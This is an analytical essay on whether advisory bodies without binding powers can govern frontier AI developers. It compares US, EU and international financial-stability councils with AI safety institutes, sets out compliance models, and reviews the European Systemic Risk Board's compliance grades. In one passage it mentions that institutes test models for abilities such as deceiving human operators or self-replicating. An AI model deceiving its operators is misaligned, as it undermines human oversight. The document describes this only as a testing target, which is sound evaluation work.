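# Can advisory risk councils without binding powers govern frontier AI?

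## What advisory risk councils are and what they can do

An advisory risk council is a public body that watches for dangers to a whole system. It may collect information, issue warnings and make recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to act. Governments created the best-known examples after the 2008 crisis to monitor the financial system: the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board in the European Union, and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies. Since 2023, several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, which test AI models and advise on their risks, usually with access that companies grant voluntarily. Whether advice alone can govern those companies depends partly on what the founding texts allow such bodies to do and partly on what counts as governing.

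### Systemic risk and the crisis of 2008

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads and disrupts the whole. Trouble spread this way after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that its investors treated as nearly as safe as a bank account, had lent money to Lehman, and its losses pushed the value of its shares below the expected one dollar. Investors then pulled money out of other money market funds, including funds that had lent Lehman nothing. Many ordinary companies relied on those funds for loans of a few weeks to cover wages and supplies, and they suddenly struggled to borrow.

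No US agency then had the job of looking across all these markets. Each regulator oversaw its own banks, brokers or funds. Some observers argued that this separation, and the gaps between regulators, had kept them from responding to the build-up of risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. A council of regulators was supposed to make them work together and consider dangers beyond their usual remits. Economists call this approach macroprudential policy, which means financial regulation aimed at the stability of the whole system rather than of single firms.

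Other governments drew much the same lesson. In April 2009 the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies turned the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board. The European Union adopted the law creating its own board in November 2010, four months after the US council was created.

### Four kinds of body

Sections 111 to 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, set out the US council's structure and powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), amended in 2019 and 2025, established the European board. The charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012) is an agreement among its members and, under Article 23, is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations.

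The AI institutes have a weaker legal basis. Britain's began with a policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in a 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The US institute, which also started as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. It still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

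| | US council | European board | Financial Stability Board | AI safety institutes (UK, US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding text** | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, 2010 | G20 decision and first charter, 2009; new charter, 2012 | UK: policy paper, 2023. US: unit of a standards agency, announced in 2023 |
| **Members** | 10 with votes: Treasury Secretary (chair), heads of eight federal agencies, one insurance expert. 5 without votes | With votes: European Central Bank president (chair) and vice-president, national central bank governors, heads of three EU supervisory authorities, one European Commission representative, four advisory committee members. National supervisors attend without votes | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 economies and the EU; 10 international bodies (2018 list) | Government staff; no member agencies |
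| **Addressees** | Financial regulators and Congress; companies through designation | The EU, member states, EU and national authorities | Member governments and standard-setting bodies | AI companies and the institute's own government |
| **Rights to information** | Data from regulators; can require reports from financial companies | Authorities must supply what it needs, normally in aggregate form | What members share | What companies agree to provide |
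| **Powers** | Recommend under comply or explain; designate companies | Warn; recommend under "act or explain"; publish | Agree on standards; peer review | Test, research and advise |

The bodies differ a good deal in what they can find out. The US council can require reports from banks and other financial companies through the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. It must first consult the company's regulator and use existing data where it can. If it still can't tell from the reports and talks with management whether a company threatens the financial system, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company.

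The European board cannot go to companies this way, so it asks the EU's supervisory authorities for data, usually for figures that do not identify single institutions. When it wants data on one bank, it has to explain why that bank matters to the financial system, and the supervisory authority can send the request back for a better justification. The AI institutes deal with companies directly. They may be able to examine a company's product more closely than the European board can examine a bank's books, but only for as long as the company agrees.

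### What happens after a recommendation

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company, regulator or government that receives a recommendation must follow it or give reasons for not doing so. Both the US council and the European board work under such a rule, but their procedures differ.

Under the U.S. Code, the council can recommend that a regulator apply new or stricter standards to a financial activity that could spread problems from firm to firm, or even ban the activity. It first consults the regulator and publishes its proposal for public comment, and it must consider the cost to long-term economic growth. Once the council issues the recommendation, the regulator has 90 days to impose the standards, impose similar ones that the council finds acceptable, or explain in writing why it will not. The council then reports to Congress on whether the regulator acted. The law sets no penalty for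 a weak explanation. When two agencies disagree over which of them supervises a firm, the council can also propose a nonbinding settlement by a two-thirds vote.

The European board needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation. Each recommendation sets a timeline, and the addressee must report what it has done, and justify anything it has not done, to the board, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (where member governments sit) and the Commission. If the board decides that the justification is inadequate, it can tell the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament may then call in the board's chair to present that decision, but only if the recommendation was public. Recommendations are confidential unless the board votes separately, by a two-thirds majority, to publish them. Addressees do not have to reply to the board's warnings.

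The Financial Stability Board has no reply deadline, and its members decide by consensus rather than majority vote. Article 10 of its *Articles of Association* (2013) lets members withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with their own law or policy. Members do promise to implement international financial standards and to undergo peer review, in which other member states assess how far a state has carried out agreed standards. The board reports periodically on how well its members keep these commitments.

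### The US council is not purely advisory

Unlike the other bodies, the US council can place nonbank financial companies, such as insurers and asset managers, under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives it this power, called designation, and the decision binds the company. Before designating a company, the council must find that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. It must weigh factors such as the company's borrowing, its ties to other large firms and how far another regulator already supervises it.

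Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving (seven when all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury Secretary. An administration that dislikes the power can therefore leave it unused. By contrast, since a 2019 amendment, the European board's founding law has barred anyone who holds a function in a member state's central government from being a member.

The Federal Reserve also needs the consent of two-thirds of the council to take harsher measures against a designated company, or a bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets, that it finds poses a grave threat to financial stability. With that consent, it can stop the company's mergers, restrict its products, end activities and, as a last resort, force it to sell assets.

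Powers like these can serve as a backstop, a binding power held by the council or by someone else that can be used if advice is ignored. They make it hard to use the US council as evidence that advice works on its own. When a company that fears designation changes its business after the council expresses concern, it may be responding to the advice, the threat of designation, or both. The European board is a better comparison, but it is imperfect because the board can confidentially warn the Council of the EU so that governments can decide whether to declare a financial emergency.

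### Advice to regulators and advice to companies

The financial councils mostly advise regulators and governments. Their advice reaches a bank when a regulator accepts a recommendation and writes a rule that the bank must obey, so the council has to persuade the regulator but not the bank. Council members are often among those being advised. The chair of the US securities regulator votes on recommendations that may be addressed to that agency, and Europe's central bank governors vote on advice to their own countries.

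AI safety institutes deal with companies directly, mainly through pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the company makes it available. The British policy paper listed what the institute would look for, including help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, weak safeguards, and abilities such as deceiving human operators or self-replicating. It also said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would leave release decisions to others. If a company disregards the findings, the institute has no rule to enforce unless another body makes one.

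DualChem, which FedScoop described in October 2026, is an example of what such work produces. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US center. The questions are ambiguous because the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's head of policy said that the analysis and the policy decisions had to come from the government. The center can pass such findings to developers, but it cannot make them change their models.

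An institute with a weak legal basis is also vulnerable to its own government. In November 2026 the US center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US financial council, by contrast, must by law report to Congress every year. Each voting member must also sign a statement that either confirms that everyone is taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability or describes what more they should do.

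### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House invited all three to discuss voluntary tests of their models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to press reports cited in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

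A bank can look up the $250 billion threshold in the statute, but the AI frontier moves with each new generation of models, so somebody has to keep deciding which models belong to it. An executive order of June 2026 gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, who uses a classified benchmark, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may then offer officials up to 30 days' access before the model goes to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

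### Four tests of meaningful governance

A body can be useful without governing anybody. The British institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and it could achieve that even if every company ignored its advice. To say that advice meaningfully governs an addressee is a stronger claim, and it has to pass four tests:

1. **Change:** the addressee did something it would not otherwise have done.
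2. **Cost:** the action was costly to the addressee, in money, time, lost business or political trouble.
3. **Timing:** it came in time to reduce the risk that prompted the advice.
4. **Tracing:** the change can be traced to the advice, and not only to something else that happened around the same time.

Suppose the European board recommends that a country limit mortgages to a multiple of the borrower's income, and a year later the country reports that it has done so. The country has officially complied, but the advice changed nothing if the central bank had already drafted the limit. If the limit is so loose that no bank has to turn a customer away, it imposes very little burden. If house prices have already collapsed, the limit comes too late to restrain that boom. And if the International Monetary Fund was pressing for the same limit in the same month, the change may be real and burdensome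 but hard to credit to the board.

The tests also apply to AI companies with some adjustment, mostly to timing. A regulator can tighten a mortgage rule in stages as a boom develops, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) after publishing them, so advice about the dangers of publishing them has to arrive before release. How much a company gives up by following advice also matters. Repairing a safeguard that testers have broken may take engineers a few days, and the company might well have wanted the repair anyway. Postponing a launch while competitors go ahead is a larger sacrifice and better evidence that the advice had some influence.

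Tracing is the hardest test to pass, partly because the parties have reasons to understate or overstate outside influence. A regulator may not want to admit that it acted under pressure, while an AI company may be glad to credit a government institute with improvements it had already planned. Some of the European board's recommendations and many exchanges between AI companies and the institutes that test their models also never become public, so a lack of visible influence is only weak evidence that there was none.

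## Why advice without legal force might work, or fail

Companies and regulators sometimes act on advice they are free to ignore. This is puzzling when a recommendation would lose a company money and nobody can punish it for refusing, because the company then seems to have little reason to comply. Scholars of regulation and international law have proposed several explanations, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

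### New information

The simplest reason advice might work is that it tells the recipient something new. A bank can see its own holdings but not its competitors', so it may not realize that ten other banks would have to sell the same bonds in the same bad week. A council with data from all of them can point this out, and if the bank then sees that it would lose money, it has a selfish reason to act. Pre-release testing works the same way when testers find a flaw that the developer wants to fix for its own reasons.

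For this to happen, the addressee must believe the council and must itself be exposed to the danger. The second condition often fails with systemic risk, because much of the damage falls on others. A bank may learn that its collapse would ruin other firms and still have no financial reason to act differently.

Advice can also help people inside a company who already agree with it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on years of interviews and observation in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take a visiting inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the fix. Safety staff at an AI company could use an institute's findings in much the same way. The mine inspectors had legal powers, though, which gave head office a stronger reason to act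 than advice alone would have.

Nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted. When asked why, managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. An advisory council cannot appeal to the law, but it can hope to persuade AI developers that its advice is right.

### Embarrassment and the duty to explain

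Publicity gives the recipients of advice a reason to follow it even when they disagree. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their company's. This suggests that publicity can influence managers even when it has little effect on profits.

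But those executives had been accused of wrongdoing, and rejecting a recommendation is less shameful than breaking a law, especially on a technical question where experts disagree. In a 2012 book review for Jotwell, an online law journal, the business law scholar Bill Bratton recalled that American managers in the 1980s abandoned unwritten understandings with workers and creditors almost overnight because the costs and benefits had changed, even though they had spent decades building trust. Concern for its reputation may therefore restrain a company in ordinary years but fail to do so when the most money is at stake. Researchers have measured the effects of publicity in other fields, including audits and public blacklists.

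A duty to give reasons adds to the pressure by putting the refusal in writing. Someone senior has to write a justification, critics and legislators can challenge it, and if the danger materializes, the letter proves that the addressee knew about it. This works only if the recommendation is specific and someone competent reads the reply. A regulator asked to "strengthen risk management" can reply by describing what it already does. Under the US law, a poor explanation has few consequences for the regulator unless Congress or the press takes an interest. The duty may even make refusal easier, since an agency that has sent its letter on time can say it has met its obligations.

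### Investors, customers and peers

A public warning also reaches the company's lenders, insurers and customers. Lenders may ask for higher interest, insurers may raise premiums or exclude the risk, and customers may go elsewhere. Ignoring the advice can therefore cost the company money even though the council has imposed no penalty.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* describes two European industries, plastics and paper, that agreed to regulate themselves on environmental matters. Governments did little to check that either industry kept its promises. The plastics scheme achieved little, while the paper scheme did better because strong market incentives made up for the lack of government control.

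Market pressure depends on who bears the risk. Lenders who expect the government to rescue a bank have little reason to charge that bank more. Insurers set premiums by the claims they might have to pay, so damage beyond a policy's limit doesn't affect the price. Customers may be happy with a product whose dangers fall on strangers. In finance, a warning can also cause the harm it describes, because depositors may withdraw their money if a council names a fragile bank. This is a good reason to keep some warnings confidential, but confidential warnings create no market pressure.

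Peers can apply pressure too, if they meet regularly and can see what the others are doing. Officials who must defend their country's record in front of foreign colleagues may want to have something to report. But those colleagues know they will have to defend their own records too, so they have a reason to be gentle. Among companies, Ayres and Braithwaite argue, industry associations can often discipline members whose bad behavior might bring stricter regulation on everyone. This pressure works only while companies believe stricter regulation is possible.

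### The threat of binding rules

Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". Lawmakers or officials let an industry govern itself but may step in with binding rules if the results disappoint them. Héritier and Lehmkuhl stress that whether firms respond depends on how likely they think lawmakers are to act and what they expect lawmakers to do. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of the same two industries, found that the threat of legislation had made firms in both willing to regulate themselves.

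The threat of legislation was weaker than it could have been because the European Commission was divided. Its environment department would have preferred legislation, while its enterprise department liked self-regulation. A company that can see such a split has less reason to expect a law. The threat also has to last until companies have carried out their commitments. The plastics industry made its commitments under pressure but faced no comparable pressure to carry them out.

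Companies can often ignore a regulator whose only penalty is very severe. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. The agency can do that politically only after an extraordinary offense, so stations can ignore it the rest of the time. Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid instead. A regulator starts with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through a warning letter, a fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's license and finally revocation. Companies can believe that defying one step will lead to the next, so persuasion should settle most cases.

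An advisory council occupies only the bottom of such a pyramid, so others have to supply the upper levels. Braithwaite and other researchers found a group of Australian agencies, including the central bank, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than others did.

### A simple model of compliance

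The mechanisms can be combined in one inequality. A company complies when

**C < pB + R**

Here C is the cost of following the advice, minus anything the company gains from doing so. p is the chance that refusal brings a binding measure, and B is what that measure would cost the company. R is the loss of reputation from refusing, including any business lost as a result. New information can lower C by showing the company its own exposure. Publicity, a duty to explain and peer pressure raise R. The threat of a binding measure, known as the shadow of hierarchy, is represented by p and B.

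In a hypothetical case, following the advice costs a company $50 million, a binding measure would cost it $300 million, and refusing the advice would do $5 million of damage to its reputation.

| Chance of a binding measure (p) | Expected cost of refusing (pB + R) | Cost of complying (C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 50 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 60 + 5 = 65 | 50 | Comply |

The company's decision changes at p = 0.15. The advice is equally good in both rows, which differ only in how likely the company thinks lawmakers are to impose a binding measure. If it saw no chance of one, it would comply only if the damage to its reputation exceeded 50, ten times the assumed amount.

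The television example also fits the model. Suppose the only available sanction would cost the company 3,000, but the company thinks the chance of anyone using it is one in a hundred. The expected cost of refusing is then 30 + 5 = 35, and the company refuses. A sanction of only 300 with a 20 percent chance of being used would have persuaded it.

Only the amount by which compliance lowers the chance of a new law counts towards p. If the company expects a 30 percent chance of a new law when it refuses and 25 percent when it complies, then p is 0.05 and its expected loss from refusing is only 20. A government that seems determined to legislate anyway gives companies little reason to follow advice in the meantime.

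A third choice is to wait. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that firms may rationally delay complying, even with rules worth obeying, if they can negotiate later without facing a heavier penalty. A company in the second row could do nothing this year, watch whether a bill makes progress, and comply only if it does. By then, it would be too late to follow advice about a product launch.

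The model simplifies by treating a company as a single calculating owner. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat of punishing the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These are one official's impressions, but they suggest that a backstop matters partly because it reassures willing companies that others won't get away with cheating. Threats can also do harm. Managers who see themselves as responsible resent being treated as crooks, and Ayres and Braithwaite warn that heavy punishment can provoke organized resistance. A higher p may therefore lose a council some goodwill.

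### When a rival refuses

C also depends on what competitors do. Suppose an institute advises two AI companies to postpone their launches by a month. Waiting costs each of them 50 if both wait. If one launches anyway, it takes customers from the other, whose cost of waiting rises to 80. With p = 0.2, refusing still costs 65, so each company does whatever it expects its rival to do.

Below p = 0.15, each company refuses whatever the other does, and above p = 0.25 both comply. Between those values either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. A council without any powers could be useful here by getting the companies to commit at the same time and letting each check on the other. One competitor outside its reach, perhaps in another country, could still undo the arrangement.

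A rival's refusal can also lower R, because a company attracts less blame when it is one of several that refused, and it can raise p if lawmakers lose patience with the whole industry. These effects push in opposite directions, but a company loses customers within weeks, while legislation can take years.

### Why good advice goes unheeded

Following advice about systemic risk means accepting a loss now for a benefit that may come much later. A limit on mortgages reduces a bank's business this quarter. The benefit is a crisis that doesn't happen, possibly five years later under different managers and ministers, so nobody can ever observe it. During a boom, politicians therefore have little to gain from backing a council against an industry, and companies know it. In the model, p is low when prevention would be most useful and rises sharply after a crash, when the advice can help only with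 the next one.

A council made up of agency heads may weaken its own advice. Each member has reasons to protect their agency's budget, independence and past decisions, and can argue for softer wording when the council considers a recommendation to that agency. The other members may agree because their own agencies could be next. Where a council decides by consensus, as the Financial Stability Board does, a single reluctant member can hold up a decision. A council of outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would know less, and its members would have no agencies of their own in which to carry out the advice.

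Warnings lose force when a council repeats them and nothing happens. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a crisis occurs in 5 percent of years and a council warns before 90 percent of crises. If it also warns in 10 percent of calm years, the chance of a crisis after a warning is about 32 percent, which is worth acting on. If it warns in half of calm years, that chance is only about 9 percent. A sensible bank would give much less weight to the second council's warnings, even though they precede as many crises as the first council's.

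A council's officials have an incentive to warn too often, because people will remember a crisis the council missed for longer than a false alarm.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

A council that wants to look effective can also choose advice it expects the recipients to accept. This need not be cynical, since officials who have limited time and need good relations with the recipients will naturally prefer proposals with some chance of success.

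In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) identified the same problem in research on treaties. Other scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states mostly keep their international agreements without enforcement. They argued that when states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous texts, a lack of administrative capacity or economic changes beyond their control. They therefore recommended help, transparency and discussion rather than punishment.

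Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply with treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

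A council's acceptance rate can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose the burden of following each of ten possible recommendations ranges from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and the burden of refusing any one of them is 35. The addressee will accept the three least burdensome. A council that issues all ten has an acceptance rate of 30 percent, while one that issues only those three has a rate of 100 percent, yet the addressee does the same things in both cases. If the addressee had already planned to do two of the three, each council has caused one change.

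Suppose a stronger backstop raises the penalty for refusal to 65. The addressee will then accept six recommendations instead of three. The cautious council now issues six, so its acceptance rate is still 100 percent even though the amount of accepted advice has doubled.

Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar discussed in Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), separates compliance from effectiveness because a rule is effective only if it caused the behavior. To assess effectiveness, Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Researchers can't observe depth directly, but they can estimate it from the situation when the states signed, or from the trend before then. For a council's recommendations, they could look for drafts, budgets or announcements that show what the recipient was already planning.

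Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating by suspending their agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point applies to advice too. A good record on easy advice doesn't show that addressees would accept hard advice.

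Selection can also make a council look less influential than it is. Officials may settle easy matters by phone and save formal recommendations for the disputes that remain, so the council could have considerable influence even if few of its formal recommendations are accepted.

### The case for staying nonbinding

Many scholars of "soft law", meaning rules and commitments without full legal force, don't think these weaknesses show that a council should have binding powers. Shaffer and Pollack collect their arguments that soft rules take less time and effort to negotiate, are easier to revise when the facts change, and are less threatening to governments that guard their sovereignty. Soft rules also suit subjects where nobody yet knows the right answer.

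Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose work the article draws on, also reject a sharp division between hard and soft law. They assess a rule by how precise it is, how strictly it obliges the parties, and whether a third party interprets and applies it. A recommendation that imposes only a weak obligation can still be strong in other respects. The European board's recommendations, for example, can be precise, and the board itself judges the replies.

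The most plausible advantage of non-binding advice is speed. Governments bargain harder over binding commitments, and companies have more reason to fight them in court, as the insurer MetLife did after the US council designated it. A council that expects court challenges will write more slowly and cautiously. But fast advice is of limited use if the recipient takes two years to consider it.

An advisory council may learn more than a regulator because a company that expects help rather than a fine has less reason to hide an embarrassing flaw. In Ayres and Braithwaite's fieldwork, inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned much more than those who arrived as police. But Ayres and Braithwaite add that people gave information partly because they feared punishment and thought cooperation would protect them. They would have no such reason to help an agency that never punished anyone.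 A council that relies on voluntary access may also soften its findings to avoid losing that access.

The boldest claim for soft law is that it allows deeper cooperation, since governments will promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. This conflicts with the tariff model, in which deeper cooperation needs stronger punishment. Both may be right about different things, because governments probably do sign more ambitious texts when the texts are nonbinding, but the commitments are just as hard to carry out. Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence of what governments do, beyond the ambitious wording they sign.

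International finance is soft-law scholars' favorite example. National regulators coordinate through bodies whose decisions have no legal force, yet people often rely on the resulting rules, as Brummer points out in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (2010). He argues that the rules are "harder" than they look, and in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* he attributes this to pressure from reputation, markets and institutions, while acknowledging that the system has flaws.

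In his review of that book, Bratton accepted that the pressure is real, but he also noted that it comes from many different organizations. They include the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which lend money, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and puts pressure on uncooperative states. A country that follows a nonbinding standard because it needs a loan is responding to pressure from the lender, even if the body that wrote the standard can't apply any. Finance is therefore a weaker precedent for a council that has no such organizations to back it.

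Shaffer and Pollack show that soft law is not always a first step towards hard law. Governments and private groups sometimes promote one to undermine the other. In their main example, the United States and the European Union used both kinds against each other in their dispute over genetically modified foods. An industry could similarly welcome an advisory council and then cite it as a reason not to legislate. If lawmakers accepted that argument, p would fall, and the council would lose much of the influence that had made it look like an adequate substitute for a law.

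## European Systemic Risk Board: the record of replies to its advice

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) grades the replies to its recommendations and has published many of the results, which give some idea of how often authorities act on advice they are free to refuse. The grades need careful reading because a government can get a good grade while rejecting one of the board's main requests.

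### From warning to grade

When the board finds a significant risk, it can issue a warning, which needs a simple majority of the members present, or recommend particular action, which needs a two-thirds majority. The European Union regulation that founded the board requires it to tell the Council of the EU before deciding whether to publish either one, early enough for the Council to react. The governments that sit on the Council are often the addressees, so they learn in advance that the board may publish something that embarrasses them. Addressees can also publish a response.

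The addressee of a recommendation replies on a standard form. The board's technical committee, which consists mostly of officials from national central banks and supervisors, appoints a team to grade the replies. At least two assessors examine each country, and nobody grades their own authority. The team discusses its preliminary findings with the addressees, who can supply more information before the team settles the grades. Because the assessors are grading their peers, they have some reason to be lenient.

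Grading replies takes a long time. Six countries had to reply to one set of housing recommendations by the end of October 2022. They discussed the draft findings with the assessors in March 2023, and the board published the grades that September. Publication is the main penalty for a poor reply. The board said it would publish its assessments to try to put more force behind its recommendations, according to MLex's *European Systemic Risk Board*, a news summary about the board's handbook for grading replies.

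### What the grades measure

The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024), which grades Germany and Austria, gives the full scale:

| Grade | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully compliant** | The addressee did everything recommended | 1 |
| **Largely compliant** | It met the objectives almost entirely; only negligible requirements remain | 0.75 |
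| **Partially compliant** | It met the most important requirements, with some deficiencies | 0.5 |
| **Materially non-compliant** | It met some requirements, leaving a significant deficiency | 0.25 |
| **Non-compliant** | It met almost none of the requirements | 0 |
| **Sufficiently explained** | It did not act, but gave complete and well-argued reasons | 1 |
| **Insufficiently explained** | It did not act, and its reasons were inadequate | 0 |

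For each recommendation, the assessors score the content of the country's response, its proportionality to the risk, and the country's reporting. Content counts for three-quarters of the score and the other two for an eighth each. The assessors then average the country's scores across recommendations and convert the average back into a grade. An average of 0.90 or more makes a country fully compliant, 0.65 to 0.90 largely compliant, and 0.40 to 0.65 partially compliant.

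The Netherlands shows how this averaging can hide a refusal to act. In 2019 the board advised it to lower its loan-to-value limit, which allowed mortgages of up to 100 percent of a home's value. The board also advised it to make banks hold more capital against mortgages, and to reform taxes and housing policies that encouraged people to borrow. The Dutch government refused to lower the limit, and the assessors found its reasons inadequate. It still scored 0.125 on that recommendation because it had reported properly, and it scored 1 on each of the other two. The average is 0.71, so the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) lists the Netherlands as "largely compliant".

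In the previous round the Netherlands had been only partially compliant, and its position on the mortgage limit had not changed since. Its grade rose because the assessors graded the recommendation on taxes and housing policy for the first time. Without that recommendation, its average would have been 0.56 and it would have stayed "partially compliant".

Belgium was also graded "largely compliant", but for a different response. The board had advised it to adopt legally binding limits on risky mortgages. Within four months the Belgian central bank published nonbinding limits instead and told lenders to follow them or explain why not. The share of new loans with high loan-to-value ratios fell, although loans to landlords still exceeded the central bank's tolerance. The assessors accepted that Belgium had followed the spirit of the advice. The same grade can therefore describe a country that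 pursued the board's aim by softer means or one that flatly refused part of the advice.

A country can be graded "fully compliant" without doing everything the board recommended. In December 2021 the board advised Germany to adopt a loan-to-value limit, raise bank capital and monitor household debt more closely. It also advised limits tied to borrowers' incomes if the monitoring showed a need for them. Germany raised capital requirements and improved its monitoring, but it adopted neither kind of limit. Its financial supervisor publicly urged lenders to be careful. The assessors accepted Germany's reasons and graded it fully compliant overall, but noted that such statements were unlikely to have the same effect as limits.

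One of those reasons was that the average loan-to-value ratio on new loans had fallen from 83 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in late 2022. The assessors acknowledged that these figures, which came from a single credit broker, might not represent the whole market. The ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2023) explains that in 2016 the board recommended closing gaps in property data across the EU. Yet German lenders did not deliver the first figures for a new official mortgage data collection until May 2023.

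Giving full marks for a good explanation is reasonable if the aim is to check whether authorities have taken the advice seriously. National authorities may know something about their own housing market that the board has missed. But the grades then measure the quality of the reply as much as any change in policy. They also don't measure results. For tax and housing reforms in the 2019 group, the assessors checked whether the policies were going in the right direction, but not whether they were complete or would reduce the risk enough.

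### How often countries complied

The overall grades are mostly high:

| Recommendation and round | Overall grades |
|---|---|
| **Countercyclical buffer, second round** | All addressees fully or largely compliant |
| **Housing, 2019 recommendations, second round (2022)** | 1 fully, 3 largely, 2 partially compliant |
| **Housing, 2019 recommendations, final round (2023)** | 3 fully, 2 largely, 1 partially compliant |
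| **Housing, 2021 recommendations, first round (2024)** | 2 fully compliant |

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. The recommendation concerns how authorities should set the buffer rate, which probably makes it easier to follow than advice to impose a particular limit on mortgages. The results come from a summary by the legal news service JD Supra.

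The final round on the 2019 housing advice covered 18 requests. The ESRB counted action on 13 and inaction on four, and it considered the inaction justified in two of those four cases. It could not assess the remaining request because Finland had not passed the law it depended on. The country chapters seem to describe five cases of inaction. Denmark said it had adopted no measures in response to two requests, and Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden each declined to act on one. On either count, the countries acted on about two-thirds or more of the requests.

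Since the previous round, the overall grade had risen for Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden, stayed the same for Belgium and Luxembourg, and fallen for Denmark. The board nevertheless wrote that most addressees had taken further action and improved their grades.

The measures countries agreed to are more informative than how often they agreed. Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany all made banks hold more capital, but none of them adopted the new limits on borrowers that the board had advised. This may be because voters are more likely to object to limits on borrowers. Few voters notice higher capital requirements, which fall on banks, but a lower mortgage limit stops some people from buying a home, and they know the government is responsible.

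### Housing warnings from 2016 to 2021

In September 2016 the board warned eight countries about their housing markets: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In June 2019 it issued recommendations to all of them except Austria and the United Kingdom, and warned five more countries, including Germany and France. In December 2021 it issued recommendations to Austria and Germany and warned another five countries. The board therefore asked countries for specific action about two and a half to five years after first warning them.

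| | First warning | Recommendation | New limits on borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | September 2016 | December 2021 | Binding, August 2022 |
| **Finland** | September 2016 | June 2019 | Nonbinding, January 2023 |
| **Netherlands** | September 2016 | June 2019 | None by October 2022 |

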